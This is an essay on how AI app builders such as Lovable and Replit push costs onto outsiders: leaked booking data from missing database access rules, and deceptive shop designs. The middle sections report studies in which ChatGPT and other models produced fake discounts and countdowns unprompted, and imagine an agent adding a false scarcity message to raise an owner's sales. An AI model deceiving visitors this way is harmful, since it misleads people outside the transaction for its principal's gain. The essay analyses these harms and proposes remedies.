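In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. The bicycle shop's customers type their names and phone numbers into the booking form, but they did not choose the app builder and cannot cancel the shop's subscription to it.

In many apps made with Lovable, the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. The data are safe only if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each person may read or change. If the rules are missing or too loose, a stranger can download a whole table, such as a site's bookings. The site still works normally, so the owner sees nothing wrong.

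In May 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, published a scan of 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (about 10%), outsiders could reach data that access rules should have protected, including names, email addresses and secret keys for other services. Replit had an interest in the result, but the method was simple enough for others to check. Showcase apps are not a random sample of what people publish.

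The flaw entered the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data. Palmer had warned the company in March, and the company released a security scanner in April. According to Palmer, the scanner checked whether access rules existed but not whether they worked.

Lovable argues that the duty belongs to the owner, who is the person least able to carry it out. An owner who has never heard of row-level security cannot tell whether the agent implemented it correctly, even after accepting responsibility for it.

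The problem extended beyond one product. In October 2025, the security company Escape reported finding more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and over 400 exposed secrets in a scan of about 5,600 apps from several app builders. These totals count faults, not affected apps, so they cannot be compared directly with Palmer's 10%.

Some of this harm may eventually show up in the company's records. An owner whose site leaks customer data could lose business, face legal claims and leave the platform. But somebody must first discover the leak and trace it to the site. If a thief copies the phone numbers unnoticed, the owner may keep renewing for years.

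### Pages that pressure their visitors

Deceptive designs steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example with a false discount or a countdown to a fake deadline. The site's owner may even benefit from the harm.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build part of an invented online shop with ChatGPT (GPT-4). Participants had it generate a product overview or checkout page, then asked for changes that would serve a business goal, such as making a sale more likely, without asking for anything deceptive. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. ChatGPT gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern.

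The request for more sales invited persuasion, though not deception, and shop owners make such requests all the time. The study used a small sample and GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT-4 had presumably learned these designs from existing shops, so the result isn't evidence about the effects of training on commercial signals.

A second study, *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), asked four families of models for single parts of an online shop, such as a search box or a review section. More than a third of the 312 parts contained a deceptive design. That is lower than 20 out of 20, but a page has many parts. If each part independently had a one-in-three chance of containing a deceptive design, 87% of five-part pages would contain at least one.

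Suppose an agent adds the line "Only 2 repair slots left this week" to the bicycle shop's page and shows it every week, even when the calendar is empty. More visitors book, so the owner renews. The agent has raised the owner's income and the company's retention at the visitors' expense, and measuring income or retention more accurately would only strengthen the case for the false message. Training on users' commercial success could therefore make such designs more common, although no published experiment has tested this with a coding agent.

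### Bringing the costs in

Security scans before publishing are the most widely used remedy. Lovable (2026) announced in June that it now scans every app automatically when its owner publishes it. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for missing row-level rules and similar mistakes, but it does not check the app's own code for logic flaws. A slower, free scan does, but the owner has to start it. Replit automatically checks a project's external packages for known vulnerabilities and offers scans by an agent to paying customers.

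Lovable asks owners to review critical security findings before they publish, but lets them publish anyway unless their workspace forbids it. A failed build always blocks publishing, partly because broken code may not run at all. As a result, the default rule lets through security faults that harm other people while blocking the build failures that owners would notice themselves.

A stricter rule that blocked apps with critical security findings from being published would look bad in an A/B test. Suppose 5% of projects normally reach publication, a tenth of those have a critical finding, and half of those apps' owners give up when blocked. The publish rate would fall to 4.75%. A company that judged the rule by publish rate would drop it, even though every lost publication was an unsafe app. The company should instead count only published apps that pass the scan, though the scan would still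 miss some vulnerabilities. Lovable warns that its checks cannot guarantee security and recommends a professional review for apps that handle sensitive data.

The cost of failed work would become visible if companies reported cost per working feature:

cost per working feature = everything the user paid, including repairs ÷ features that pass an independent check.

If one agent charges $30 for ten features, nine of which work, and another charges $20 for ten, five of which work, the second looks a third cheaper but costs more per working feature ($4.00 compared with $3.33). Lovable and Replit both show customers what each request cost, but their pricing pages don't include the number of features that work. Replit's ViBench already tests whether features work, so the company could publish the cost per working feature for its own agent.

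Refunds for failed repairs would go further, because they would change what the company earns as well as what it measures. In the earlier example, refunding the four repairs would turn 48 cents of extra profit into a loss of 72 cents. Lovable's ten free fixes are a limited version of this. In *Would replit consider an appeal system to get refunds on rollbacks*, a Replit user proposed a broader version in which an AI system would decide whether undoing the agent's work qualified for a refund.

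Such a scheme needs a way to tell a failed repair from a change of mind, or users could claim refunds for work they intend to keep. A company could begin with cases that are easy to check, such as a second repair of the same error within a day. The shop's owner would still have to notice the double bookings before she could claim a refund.

Refunds would not help visitors whom a page deceives, because the right to claim one belongs to the owner, who profits from the deception. The scan at publication could look for some deceptive designs, such as a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads or a stock message that isn't connected to the database. An agent could find both by opening the page twice and reading the code. Few owners would ask for that check, so the company would have to run it by default and accept that some owners will sell less.
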